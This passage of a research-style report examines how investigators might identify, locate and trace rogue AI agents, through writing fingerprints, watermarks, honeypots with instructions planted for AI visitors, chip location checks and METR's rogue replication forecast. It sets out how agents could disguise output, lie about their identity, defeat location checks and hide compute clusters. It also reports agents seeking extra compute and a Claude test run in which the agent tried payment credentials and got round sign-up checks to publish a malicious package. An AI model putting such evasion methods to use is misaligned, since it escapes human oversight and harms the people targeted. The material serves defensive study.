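| Translated into another language and back | Not tested | 96.7% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 71.9% | 53.1% |
| Paraphrased, with formatting and punctuation removed | 55.9% | Not tested |
| Rewritten in the style of human company reports | Not tested | 29.0% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | About 14% |

Armstrong trained the original classifier without any rewritten text. When Armstrong trained another classifier on examples of all four rewriting methods in the study, it identified the right model more than 99% of the time. When Armstrong left style rewriting out of the training examples, accuracy on text rewritten that way was 83.4%. Investigators can therefore recover much of the lost evidence if they know roughly how an attacker disguises text, but the attacker can choose a method that investigators have not seen.

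An intruder may also write too little for anyone to identify the model. Modarres and colleagues found that attributions based on 50 words of heavily altered text were correct only 22% to 27% of the time. Even with unaltered text, accuracy fell below 40% on tasks that leave a model few choices, such as rewriting a supplied passage.

Intrusion logs contain more commands than prose, but commands can also be distinctive. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, Trace, that identified hacking agents' model families from the commands they typed on a decoy server. It was correct in 98% of sessions, but the test used only seven models, one from each family, and a single hacking scenario, so it was probably easier than a real investigation.

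Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues' classifier chose correctly between two Llama models from Meta 61% to 72% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It did better at distinguishing a larger model from a smaller one trained on its outputs, a process called distillation, and was correct in 75% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the pair.

Modarres and colleagues also fine-tuned two open-weight models, training them further to varying degrees. The more a model was changed, the more easily a classifier could distinguish it from the original. An operator could therefore fine-tune an open-weight model to make its output less like the samples that investigators hold, although this comparison does not show how much retraining would hide the model's family.

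### Questioning a suspect model

Investigators can learn more if the suspect model will answer their questions. Companies often sell AI services without revealing which model they use, and researchers have built tests to identify it. One test, LLMmap, identifies a model from its answers to eight prompts. According to *Invisible Traces* (2025), answers to these prompts differ greatly between models but vary little when the same model runs with different settings.

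A fixed set of questions can fail if the service refuses to discuss anything outside its subject. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, therefore adapt the questions to the service:

1. They write a question on the service's own subject that is narrow enough for one model to answer consistently.
2. They put it to the service and to a pool of known models, and compare the answers.
3. They also compare how the known models continue the service's answer, and how they respond to follow-up questions about it.
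4. They choose the known model with the most similar responses overall.

With 27 candidates, the method chose the right model 80.6% of the time and had it among the top five 92.1% of the time.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for identifying the model behind a coding agent by giving the agent small programming tasks instead of questions. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. The tasks showed whether an agent checked its own changes, how it recovered from a temporary failure, and what it did when a test contradicted the instructions. Among 24 models, the method named the right one in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. Accuracy fell to about 80% when the researchers added models missing from their reference collection, which the method should have reported as unknown.

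In *FLIPS* (2026), Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues asked models for random sequences of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Models are bad at producing random sequences, and their errors depend partly on their settings and instructions. From 32 replies, the researchers identified the right configuration 77% of the time, out of 237 configurations of 25 models. LLMmap, adapted to the same task, reached at most 33%, because its designers wanted it to ignore such differences. It usually recognised a model even after someone had removed its safety training, which would help an investigator trace the public model a criminal started from.

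These tests work only if investigators can question the suspect model. An agent breaking into a network does not normally give its victim a way to do that, so investigators could use the tests mainly on a suspicious online service or on seized weights. The answers can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues cite research called GhostPrint, which describes how a provider could train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. Someone could use the same technique to make investigators blame the wrong model.

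### Marks that developers add

Developers can also add a mark on purpose. A text watermark works by changing how software picks each word. In a simple version, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into two halves, and the software makes words from one half slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. For a passage of n words, the test is:

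z = (favoured words − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

An ordinary passage of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured ones. If a marked passage contains 140, z is about 5.7, and an unmarked passage would score that high less than once in ten million times. If a paraphrase then destroys the pattern in half of the words, the count falls to about 120 and z to 2.8. About one unmarked passage in 350 would score at least as high by luck. (The counts are invented for illustration.)

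Wang and colleagues point out that changes to individual characters can damage a watermark, and that it may disappear when an agent turns text into an action. Newer methods mark the actions instead, for example by favouring one of two equally good sequences of steps. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine controls the software that picks its words, so they can leave out this kind of watermark. Watermarks would therefore work best for models on a developer's own service, where the developer usually has logs as well.

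A mark in the weights stays with the file when someone copies it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the developer fine-tunes the model to give a strange reply to a secret prompt. If a suspect model gives the same reply to the prompt, it is probably a copy. A dishonest company could claim somebody else's model this way, so one version of the method mathematically ties the replies to one owner.

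A thief may try to remove the mark. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most marked models kept their marks after fine-tuning on either general instructions or medical conversations. The marks also survived quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a test that doesn't require marking the model in advance. It uses prompts for which the original model is almost equally likely to pick either of two next words. An unrelated model is unlikely to make the same choices across many such prompts, so a suspect model that does is probably derived from the original. If police seized a computer with an unknown model on it, a developer could use either kind of test to check whether the model was a stolen copy of its own, but neither test would help to find the computer in the first place.

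### Decoy servers for AI visitors

A defender can also set up a decoy server, or honeypot, which looks vulnerable but has no legitimate users. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov built one that could distinguish AI agents from people and from ordinary attack software. They planted instructions in the text it displayed, such as a request that any language model reading it first enter a meaningless command. Ordinary attack software could not interpret the request. A person might obey it but would take several seconds to read and type, whereas the AI agents in their tests typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

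Checking whether a visitor follows planted instructions and checking whether it replies quickly work only together, because most ordinary attack software also replies that quickly. In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight seemed to come from AI agents because the visitor followed the planted instructions. One of these visitors often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it may have been a curious human. By early 2026, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), the project had recorded over 21 million attempts and 14 possible agents, three of which passed both checks. Most of this traffic was probably opportunistic scanning for easy targets, so it is weak evidence about attacks on well-defended organisations. An agent that reasons at length before each step could also fail the speed check.

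Planted instructions may now reveal to an attacking AI that a server is a decoy. Pasquini and colleagues used such instructions to ask agents which model they were. In 30 test attacks by five recent models, no agent gave its true name. Many sent a reply, such as an empty message or "test-model", which would still show a defender that an AI was present. But the agents generally recognised the trick during the attack, and many concluded that the server was a trap.

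The researchers got much better results by making the request look like part of a normal login. One of their decoys was made to look as if it held access keys for electrical substations. It required each visitor to state which model it was running and then write several short work records, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing a change. With the same five models, this approach obtained the model's true name in 14 of 15 attacks.

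The main experiment used 15 models and two such decoys. By combining the stated name with an analysis of the writing, the researchers identified the right model in 90% to 92% of attacks. Most of that accuracy came from the agents' own statements. Analyzing the writing alone identified the right model only about half the time or less.

Agents also gave many false names without any instruction to lie. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already retired, and 12 claimed to be OpenAI's GPT-4o. A defender who believed the first name in the log would have identified the right model in only 76% of the attacks. The researchers reduced these errors by rejecting names on a list of those that models often claim falsely.

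An operator can easily tell an agent to lie about which model it is. When the researchers gave six models a false name to use, the agents used it in 92% of attacks, and the combined method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. Analysing the writing still identified the right model in 77% of the attacks in which the agent lied. This is higher than in the main experiment, probably in part because the test used fewer models and only one type of attack. The agents were not told to disguise their writing, and Armstrong's results suggest that disguising it could make them much harder to recognise.

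### Why an accurate detector can be wrong 99% of the time

Suppose that a detector catches 99% of the sessions run by one particular model and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If that model is responsible for one session in 10,000, a company that checks a million sessions can expect:

- 100 sessions from the model, of which the detector flags 99
- 999,900 other sessions, of which it wrongly flags 9,999

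share of flags that are correct = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Real conditions can be even less favourable. Of the 21 million attempts the decoy servers recorded, 14 came from possible AI agents, or about one in 1.5 million. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 210,000 attempts while finding those 14.

A second test with the same accuracy would raise the share of flags that are correct to about half, if its errors were independent of the first test's. But two classifiers that read the same text would probably make many of the same mistakes, so investigators would do better to combine a classifier with a different kind of evidence, such as network records.

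The same detector is much more useful once other evidence has narrowed the field. If investigators already know that one of 15 equally likely models carried out an attack, a positive result raises the chance that the named model is responsible from about 7% to 88%. Similarly, a DNA match is much stronger evidence against an existing suspect than against someone found by searching millions of records.

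That calculation assumes that the true source is among the 15. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise AI visitors from their actions on a page, distinguishes closed-set tests, in which the answer is always on the list, from open-set tests, in which it may not be. Most of the high accuracy figures come from closed-set tests. A classifier that can only choose from a list will always pick something on it, even when the true source is missing.

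A classifier that is allowed to give no answer may still name a model when it shouldn't. Armstrong gave a classifier this option, but after style rewriting it still gave a single wrong name for 41% of passages. Richardeau and colleagues tested their method with 10% of configurations missing from its records. It labelled only 41% of the missing configurations as unknown, and 77% of its "unknown" labels were wrong. Hugging Face would have faced the same problem with OpenAI's unreleased model.

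### One fingerprint, thousands of copies

Even a perfect match to a model would be only class evidence, unlike a full DNA profile, because every instance has the same weights. If two instances also have the same settings, instructions and task, they are equally likely to produce any given text:

likelihood ratio = P(text | instance A) ÷ P(text | instance B) = 1

The text therefore gives no reason to suspect one instance over the other. It also doesn't identify the operator or the location, since the same weights produce text in essentially the same way on a computer in Dublin or Jakarta.

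In practice, instances often differ in their instructions, settings or harness, and these differences can narrow the class. Richardeau and colleagues distinguished configurations that differed in this way. Pasquini and colleagues also built a decoy that, in 92% of attacks, identified which of four harnesses the agent was using from behaviour such as how long it waited for a slow reply and whether it hid parts of a password. But thousands of people may use the same popular harness with its standard settings, and an operator can change either in minutes.

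A developer could narrow the class further by putting a different secret mark in each business partner's copy of the model. A match would then point to one partner's copy or something copied from it. This would not work for a model that everyone downloads as the same public file.

Open-weight models make the list of candidates very long, since users publish their own fine-tuned versions. In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) estimate that the number of candidate models doubles about every six months, even if nobody fine-tunes any open model on more than one new dataset. They conclude that comparing a text with every model and user is impractical.

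A match to an unreleased model is far more informative, because only one developer should have the weights. If Hugging Face could have compared its log with samples from OpenAI's research models, a match would have pointed to OpenAI within hours. The developer would have to provide the samples or run the comparison itself, and a guilty developer might be reluctant. A match would not prove that the developer was running the intruder, because someone could have stolen the weights. A theft would also be important to discover, and the developer might not know about it.

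### What a provider's account records add

When a model runs on its developer's service, the developer can often identify the account behind an attack without analysing any writing style. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign it had detected two months earlier. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues' summary of the report, the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms and government bodies. AI agents carried out 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

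The victims could at best have learned from a fingerprint that their intruder was Claude, which would have left every Claude customer a suspect. Anthropic was much better placed because the attackers' requests passed through its own systems. It could connect attempts against 30 organisations that might each have looked like a separate incident to the victim, see which steps the humans had ordered and which the agents had chosen, and close the accounts. Linking the attack to the Chinese state required more evidence, since an account can be in a false name, and Lin's distinction between the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible also applies.

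Outsiders could check much less. An organisation with good logs could confirm that someone had tried to break in, and when. But its logs would show the commands that arrived, not whether a person or an AI had chosen them, so it could not test the figure of 80% to 90%. Other researchers could not independently test the attribution to China without the account records and any intelligence behind it. They had to rely largely on Anthropic's word, much as the public does when a government attributes an attack using secret sources.

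Attackers sometimes leave similar records where outsiders can read them. Pasquini and colleagues describe a campaign in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found session logs and configuration files that the attacker had accidentally exposed. The files showed that the attacker was using a DeepSeek model with a harness called Hermes Agent, so the researchers did not have to infer either from the agent's behaviour. A self-hosted rogue AI could keep similar files, but investigators would have to find its computer to read them, unless the AI also exposed them by accident.

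## Can a rogue AI be located through the hardware it runs on?

A rogue AI's output gives almost no clue to where it is running, but it needs chips, electricity, cooling, a network connection and money, and each of these leaves physical evidence or a record. Legitimate computers leave the same traces, and how far these traces narrow a search depends largely on the size of the AI's operation.

### What one copy of a large model needs

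An AI chip works quickly only on data in its own fast memory, so the size of a model sets the minimum number of chips:

memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight + working space

Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. They take up about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) at one byte each, or about 500 GB if the model is shrunk to half a byte per weight, as is common. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB, which holds the smaller version and leaves about 140 GB of working space. The larger version needs two servers. A model with ten trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 16 servers.

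Newer chips have more memory. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) lists about 190 GB for Nvidia's B200, about 100 GB for a workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, and about 33 GB for a gaming card, the RTX 5090. Three B200s or six of the workstation cards could hold the 500 GB version. A single gaming card could hold a model of perhaps 50 billion weights, and the RTX 5090 that Alpay and Alpay ran at full load for six hours drew a median of only 384 watts. A rogue AI that could manage with a small model would therefore be far easier to hide.

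An operator can also split one copy of a model between buildings. Each machine holds part of the model and sends a list of intermediate numbers to the next machine for every token. If each list is 32 kilobytes, a connection of one gigabyte per second can carry the lists for about 30,000 tokens a second. Delay is a bigger problem, because a token has to go through every machine before the next token can start. With 20 machines and a delay of 10 milliseconds between each machine and the next, each agent would get about five tokens a second, although the system could serve many agents at once.

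An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, and the processors, fans and other parts bring the whole server to about 10 kilowatts.

### When would a utility or a landlord notice?

A 10 kW server running all month uses about as much electricity as eight average American homes. Almost all of it turns into heat, about as much as six or seven portable heaters give off. The landlord of a small flat might well notice the heat, the noise or the bill, but the same load would be unremarkable in a workshop, a restaurant or an office.

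| Size of operation | Power | Who would probably notice | What it could pass for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | Under 1 kW | Nobody | A gaming computer |
| One server, 8 H100s | About 10 kW | A residential landlord or neighbour | A workshop or small office |
| 10 servers, 80 H100s | About 100 kW | A commercial landlord, and perhaps the utility | A company's server room |
| 1,250 servers, 10,000 H100s | 7 MW for the chips, about 12.5 MW for whole servers, plus cooling | The utility, before it connects the site | A data centre or a cryptocurrency mine |

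A 10,000-chip site needs a connection of several megawatts, which a utility usually has to plan in advance and may need to install new equipment to provide. The utility would therefore know the site's address and the name on the contract. But the name could belong to a front company, and the electricity meter can't show what the chips are computing.

Police have had a similar problem finding indoor cannabis farms, whose lamps also use a lot of power and give off heat. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that pointing a thermal camera at a home counts as a search, which normally requires a warrant. With a warrant, American police could use heat to confirm a suspicion about a particular house, but they could not lawfully scan every house in a city for hidden servers.

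Cloud companies have much better information, because they know how hard each machine is working and which customer is using it. But many customers pay to run eight chips at full power for months, so that usage alone is unlikely to stand out. A cloud company is more likely to notice an unpaid bill, a stolen card or a complaint about an attack from one of its machines.

### METR's forecast of hidden clusters

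In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an analysis of whether AI agents could escape control, earn money and multiply. It found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale.

METR expected the agents to pay for compute through ordinary work or crime. For example, they could use business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. METR estimated that 5% of the takings from this fraud would bring the agents hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour (a price assumed for illustration), $100 million would pay for about 5,700 chips running continuously for a year.

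The agents would also need a chip supplier. METR thought the agents could use shell companies to get past basic customer checks, or buy gaming cards from shops. It estimated that gaming cards made up about 10% of the computing capacity then available for running AI models.

To avoid being shut down, the agents might spread their chips over many small, concealed clusters. METR consulted experts and concluded that the agents could probably hide most of these clusters if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous. This is plausible because thousands of other tenants each draw about as much power as a 10 kW cluster in a rented office, so investigators who searched every such office would find almost nothing but legitimate businesses.

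METR's researchers disagreed about how important the threat was. A population of agents could be very hard to eliminate but not especially dangerous, since governments and companies might still keep it from using most of the world's chips. It would then have far less computing power than the legitimate developers, who could use their own AI to look for it.

The analysis was a forecast, and METR did not test it by hiding a cluster and asking investigators to find it. Events since then have supported some parts of it more than others. In 2026 agents broke into outside organisations, used stolen credentials and set up accounts, but in the cases known so far, no agent bought or rented its own AI chips. Bandcampro used Gemini to rebuild a criminal server in six minutes, which suggests that agents could quickly replace a lost site, although a small control server is much easier to replace than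 eight AI chips. Newer chips have more memory, so a cluster of a given ability needs fewer of them. Nvidia now offers its customers chip location checks, which were previously only a proposal.

### Why growth would expose the agents

Even if criminals would find it easy to steal money, critics of the forecast can doubt that agents could turn it into chips. Most of the best AI chips are in large data centres whose owners are known. Gaming cards are easier to buy, but each has little memory and the connections between them are slow, so they are poorly suited to running a very large model. An agent that wanted 10,000 data-centre chips would have to deal with fairly few suppliers.

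Agents would also need people to sign a lease, take delivery of the servers, connect them to the power and replace parts that fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 data-centre chips in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a cluster of eight chips would probably run for years without a chip failure, but a cluster of 10,000 would need about 45 replacements a year, as well as repairs to fans, power supplies and cables. The workers might not know that their employer is an AI, but investigators could trace them through their faces, phones and bank accounts, and question them.

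A larger operation also has more chances to be found. Suppose an AI runs 1,250 servers, each at a separate site with a 1% chance of exposure in any month. Investigators would find about 12 sites in the first month, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 100,000. But if finding one site doesn't lead investigators to any others, about 89% would still be hidden after a year. If each discovery leads to ten more sites, perhaps through a shared payment account or supplier, investigators would find half of the sites in about six months.

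These invented numbers show why both sides can be right. Investigators would almost certainly discover that a large hidden operation existed, but whether they could find most of it depends on how well the agents kept the sites separate. METR assumes in its forecast that agents would do this competently. Human groups struggle to keep sites separate because members know one another and get careless. Agents could plausibly do better, but copies of one model might repeat the same mistake at every site, as with the technical slips discussed earlier.

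Compute also may not be hard to buy. Some companies have rented out eight-chip servers while barely checking customers' identities, and agents need only a few lax suppliers. Stricter checks in one country could lead agents to use suppliers in another.

### How signal delay can show where a chip is

Governments could make hidden clusters harder to build if they knew where the chips were. The leading proposal is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

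maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km. The check has four steps:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable challenge.
2. The chip answers, using a secret key stored in its hardware to prove its identity.
3. The server measures the delay and draws a circle around itself with the maximum distance as its radius.
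4. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

The circles are usually too large because internet traffic may take an indirect route or be delayed by congestion, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. In one of Alpay and Alpay's tests, a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia exchanged messages with 30 landmarks. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The measurements ruled out nine of 11 false locations, including New York and Singapore, but not Reykjavik.

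The researchers did much better at locating a B200 chip when they used 169 small measuring devices run by volunteers and organisations around the world. One device gave a physically impossible result, probably because its owner had registered the wrong location. With the other 168, the researchers placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which meant the chip was within 79 km of that device. An older chip, a V100, had fewer measuring devices nearby, and the researchers could place it only within 270 km of its declared site.

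A circle with a radius of 44 km covers about 6,000 square kilometres. Locating a chip to within that area is enough to show that it is in the right country, but police would need other records to find the building it is in.

Such a system would cost little compared with a large chipmaker's profits, even by the higher estimate. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the chip software at under $1 million, and the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a lower figure for the network, less than $1 million over several years for several dozen landmarks. Both papers rely on the same 2024 report by Brass and Aarne, so their estimates are not independent.

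### Delays, relays and stolen keys

A quick reply to a server is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, because whoever controls the machine can add delay or send the traffic by a roundabout route. A chip in Singapore could therefore appear to be almost anywhere on Earth, but not easily within 100 km of London. Whoever controls the machine can also stop it from answering at all.

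Avellar and Grunewald warn that a private high-speed line could make a chip seem closer than it is. This works if the checkers allow for ordinary internet delays, because a signal on a faster line can travel farther in the same time. Radio signals also travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre, so even the strict formula can set the chip's maximum distance somewhat too low. An attacker who takes over a landmark server can falsify the measurements.

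A relay near the landmark can make the chip seem closer only if it can answer challenges itself. If it has to forward each challenge to the real chip, the delay still includes the whole journey. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key using specialised equipment, such as focused ion beams or laser microscopes. A decoy that holds the key could then stay at the approved address and answer every challenge while the chip runs somewhere else.

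Tee and Happel instead propose identifying a chip by small manufacturing differences. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. This order varies even between chips of the same model. In tests on 24 rented H200 chips, the program identified the right one 98.8% of the time from a single run and every time when it used the better match from two runs. Each challenge includes a new random number that changes the race, so a decoy can't replay an old answer.

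This gives a chip something like a human fingerprint, which its owner cannot easily change or copy. But the test takes about 2.9 seconds, which is very long for a location check. If someone found a way to run it 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not ruled out ways to speed up or simulate the test. They also don't know whether a chip's results remain stable as it ages, warms up or moves to another building.

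Like a human fingerprint, a chip's fingerprint can only be matched against a stored record, so the manufacturer would have to register each chip before selling it. The fingerprint also identifies only the chip, and an AI can move to another one.

### Older chips and chips that never answer

Location checks require software that most chips now in use do not run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that a network for locating chips by signal delay would take two to four years to build. It also cast doubt on whether the H100's protection against reinstalling old software is secure enough. If it is not, an owner could remove an update that added location checks by reinstalling an older version. Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic. They write that the whole system could be ready in about a year and that researchers have already built a rough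 version for the H100.

Nvidia has developed its own version, which customers can install. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the software estimates location from network delays rather than satellite signals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* says it was voluntary when Nvidia announced it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software for customers outside the United States that are "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

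These methods don't cover a gaming card bought in a shop, or a chip in a warehouse that nobody has switched on. Investigators could treat a chip's failure to respond as a warning, but they would learn only that the chip is missing. They would know its serial number and last known location, but not where it is now.

A chip can also pass every location check while running a rogue AI. If the agent has rented a server in an approved data centre, the chip is where its owner said it would be. Location checks would therefore mainly make it harder to build a secret cluster from diverted chips, and would do little to find an agent on somebody else's legitimate hardware.

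### American legislation

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop advanced chips from reaching China. Bill Foster, a House sponsor and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that Nvidia's products already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts agreed.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster, the lawmaker, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not put this in writing or respond to requests for comment.

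The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill later in March, a week after prosecutors announced a large smuggling case. By early December it was close to becoming law. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, but Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

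The bill does not necessarily require signal-delay checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The department could choose regular inspections or inventories instead of signal-delay checks. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also lists written certifications by American companies that all their chips are accounted for. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, so owners could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

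Even the strictest version of the bill would leave out many chips that a rogue AI could use. The bill covers chips that go to foreign countries or change hands there, so it would not apply to a cluster bought and run in Ohio. It would apparently also leave out chips already abroad, unless their owners move or transfer them.

### What chip smuggling shows

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* puts the value of the chips at $2.5 billion. At an assumed price of $300,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy about 67,000 chips, more than six times as many as the largest cluster in the table above contains.

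Avellar and Grunewald describe how the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors. They set up non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. The copies had the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, so an inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing wrong. One defendant also pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

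A signal-delay check would have been harder to fool this way, because a dummy server cannot answer a challenge. But it would not have worked while the real chips were in transit, since a chip has to be switched on and connected to reply. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend combining several methods. In one, officials would pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to the nearest American embassy or consulate. An owner who had smuggled the chip abroad would struggle to get it back in time, and examiners could check that it was not a replica.

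Sales records are weaker evidence. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply a much larger number of small resellers. Sellers can forge documents or hide behind shell companies, and an American investigator may have no legal right to see a foreign reseller's files.

The case supports METR's view in one respect, because it suggests people can move very large amounts of hardware while the official records still look correct. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Smuggling creates a stock of chips that nobody can locate through a registry, and agents might be able to buy some of them.

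But smugglers had advantages that a rogue AI might lack. The alleged scheme relied on people inside a major supplier, whom prosecutors named and charged. The chips were also going to buyers in a country whose government has little reason to enforce American export rules. A rogue AI would have to hide from the local authorities as well, unless they chose to shelter it. And nobody can tell from the schemes that prosecutors uncover how many others succeeded.

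### Four places to hide

A rogue AI could run on its developer's machines, on rented ones, on machines it had broken into or on hardware bought for it. The table gives separate ratings for how likely somebody is to notice the AI and how easy its chips would be to find once somebody suspected it was running, because the two often differ. These ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Hiding place | Chance that somebody notices | Ease of locating the chips once suspected | Best evidence |
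|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | Moderate, if the developer watches the right logs | Very easy | Records of which jobs are running on which chips |
| Rented cloud | Low to moderate | Easy, once investigators find the account | Account, payment and network records |
| Hijacked machines | High for a large model, low for a small one | Moderate | Unexplained load, bills and network traffic |
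| Privately bought hardware | Low for one server, high for thousands | Hard for one server, easy for a large site | Sales records, human helpers, power and network connections |

An agent inside its developer's data centre does not need money, a lease or a helper to reach suitable chips, and using a few more of them would not noticeably change the electricity bill. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 finding that agents might have a motive to take extra compute, because developers train them to solve problems by whatever means they can find. The developer knows where every chip is but may not know what each one is doing. OpenAI, for example, took six days to find the last running version of its research models after staff had reported that all such work had stopped.

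When a rogue AI runs on rented cloud hardware, the difficulty is mainly identifying the right customer. Investigators may trace an attack to a network address, which the cloud company can match to an account and a machine within minutes if it has kept the records. The AI can hide its address by sending its traffic through other computers. It can also rent under a false name, which better customer checks might prevent.

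Hijacking computers avoids payment, but most ordinary computers are too weak to run a large model. If a 500 GB model were spread over 60 home computers, with a 20-millisecond delay between one and the next, it would take more than a second to produce each token and about eight minutes to write 300 words. Owners would also keep switching their machines off. Poorly secured servers with AI chips would be far more useful. Their owners could notice slower work or a higher bill, as companies do when criminals secretly use their servers to mine cryptocurrency, but a university department with idle chips and no monitoring might not notice for months.

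Privately bought hardware is the hardest to find when the operation is small. Only whoever runs it can read its logs, and a landlord has little reason to suspect a server in a rented office. Investigators would probably have to start from its network traffic, or from the people and purchases connected to it. As the operation grows, it loses this advantage faster than the other three, because every new server needs another delivery and more power.

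An agent doesn't have to stay in one of these places. It could copy a 500 GB model to another machine in a little over an hour over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, or download the model from a public site if the weights are open. Investigators who trace an attack to a machine may therefore find that the AI is no longer running there. The machine would still be worth finding for its logs and payment records.

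## Can identity checks and record-keeping make AI agents traceable in advance?

Investigators who reach a server after a rogue AI has left depend on whatever records somebody kept. Governments and companies can decide beforehand what those records should contain. Similarly, police can use a number plate to trace a hit-and-run driver without studying tyre marks, because the owner had to register the car before driving it. The nearest equivalents for AI agents are cloud companies' identity checks on customers, identifiers that agents carry, logs that developers keep, and laws that make developers report incidents.

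### How Claude got an account without a phone number

Ordinary sign-up checks delayed Claude Mythos 5 but did not stop it from publishing a malicious software package during a test in 2026. According to Anthropic, Claude needed an account with PyPI, the Python software library, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It could not find a free number, so it looked for money to buy one, trying credentials for online payment companies and searching for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it looked again for an email provider and found a free, disposable one whose addresses PyPI had not blocked.

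Anthropic's later assessment counts 1,881 actions in the run. Claude had settled on its plan by action 69. It tried email providers until about action 300, looked for a phone number and money until about action 560, and published the package at around action 1,400. A human spammer might have given up long before then, but the obstacles only delayed the agent.

The last column of the table is an inference from the records that such services normally keep.

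| Check | Did it hold? | Record it probably left |
|---|---|---|
| Email providers' demand for a phone number | Yes | Failed sign-ups, with times and network addresses |
| Payment for a phone number | Yes | Failed attempts to use payment credentials |
| PyPI's test for automated sign-ups | No | Time and network address of the sign-up |
| PyPI's block on disposable email addresses | No, because this provider was not on the list | The account's email address |
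| PyPI's security software | Only after about an hour | Three versions of the package, with upload times |

The checks that worked required something scarce. A phone number costs money and usually comes from a company that keeps customer records, whereas anyone can create a disposable email address. But phone numbers are not very scarce, so an agent with a few dollars would probably have passed these checks.

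PyPI has had to deal with email addresses that are easy to obtain before. Its *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes a spam campaign that created more than 250 accounts and published over 1,500 projects. PyPI responded by refusing all new registrations from inbox.ru, which also kept honest inbox.ru users from signing up. It otherwise accepts any valid address that is not on a list of disposable providers, so it leaves part of the checking to email companies.

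None of the records in the table would have named Claude or Anthropic. PyPI could have traced the sign-up to a network address and perhaps learned from the network's owner who was using it. Anthropic's own transcript connected all the steps.

### Customer checks for compute

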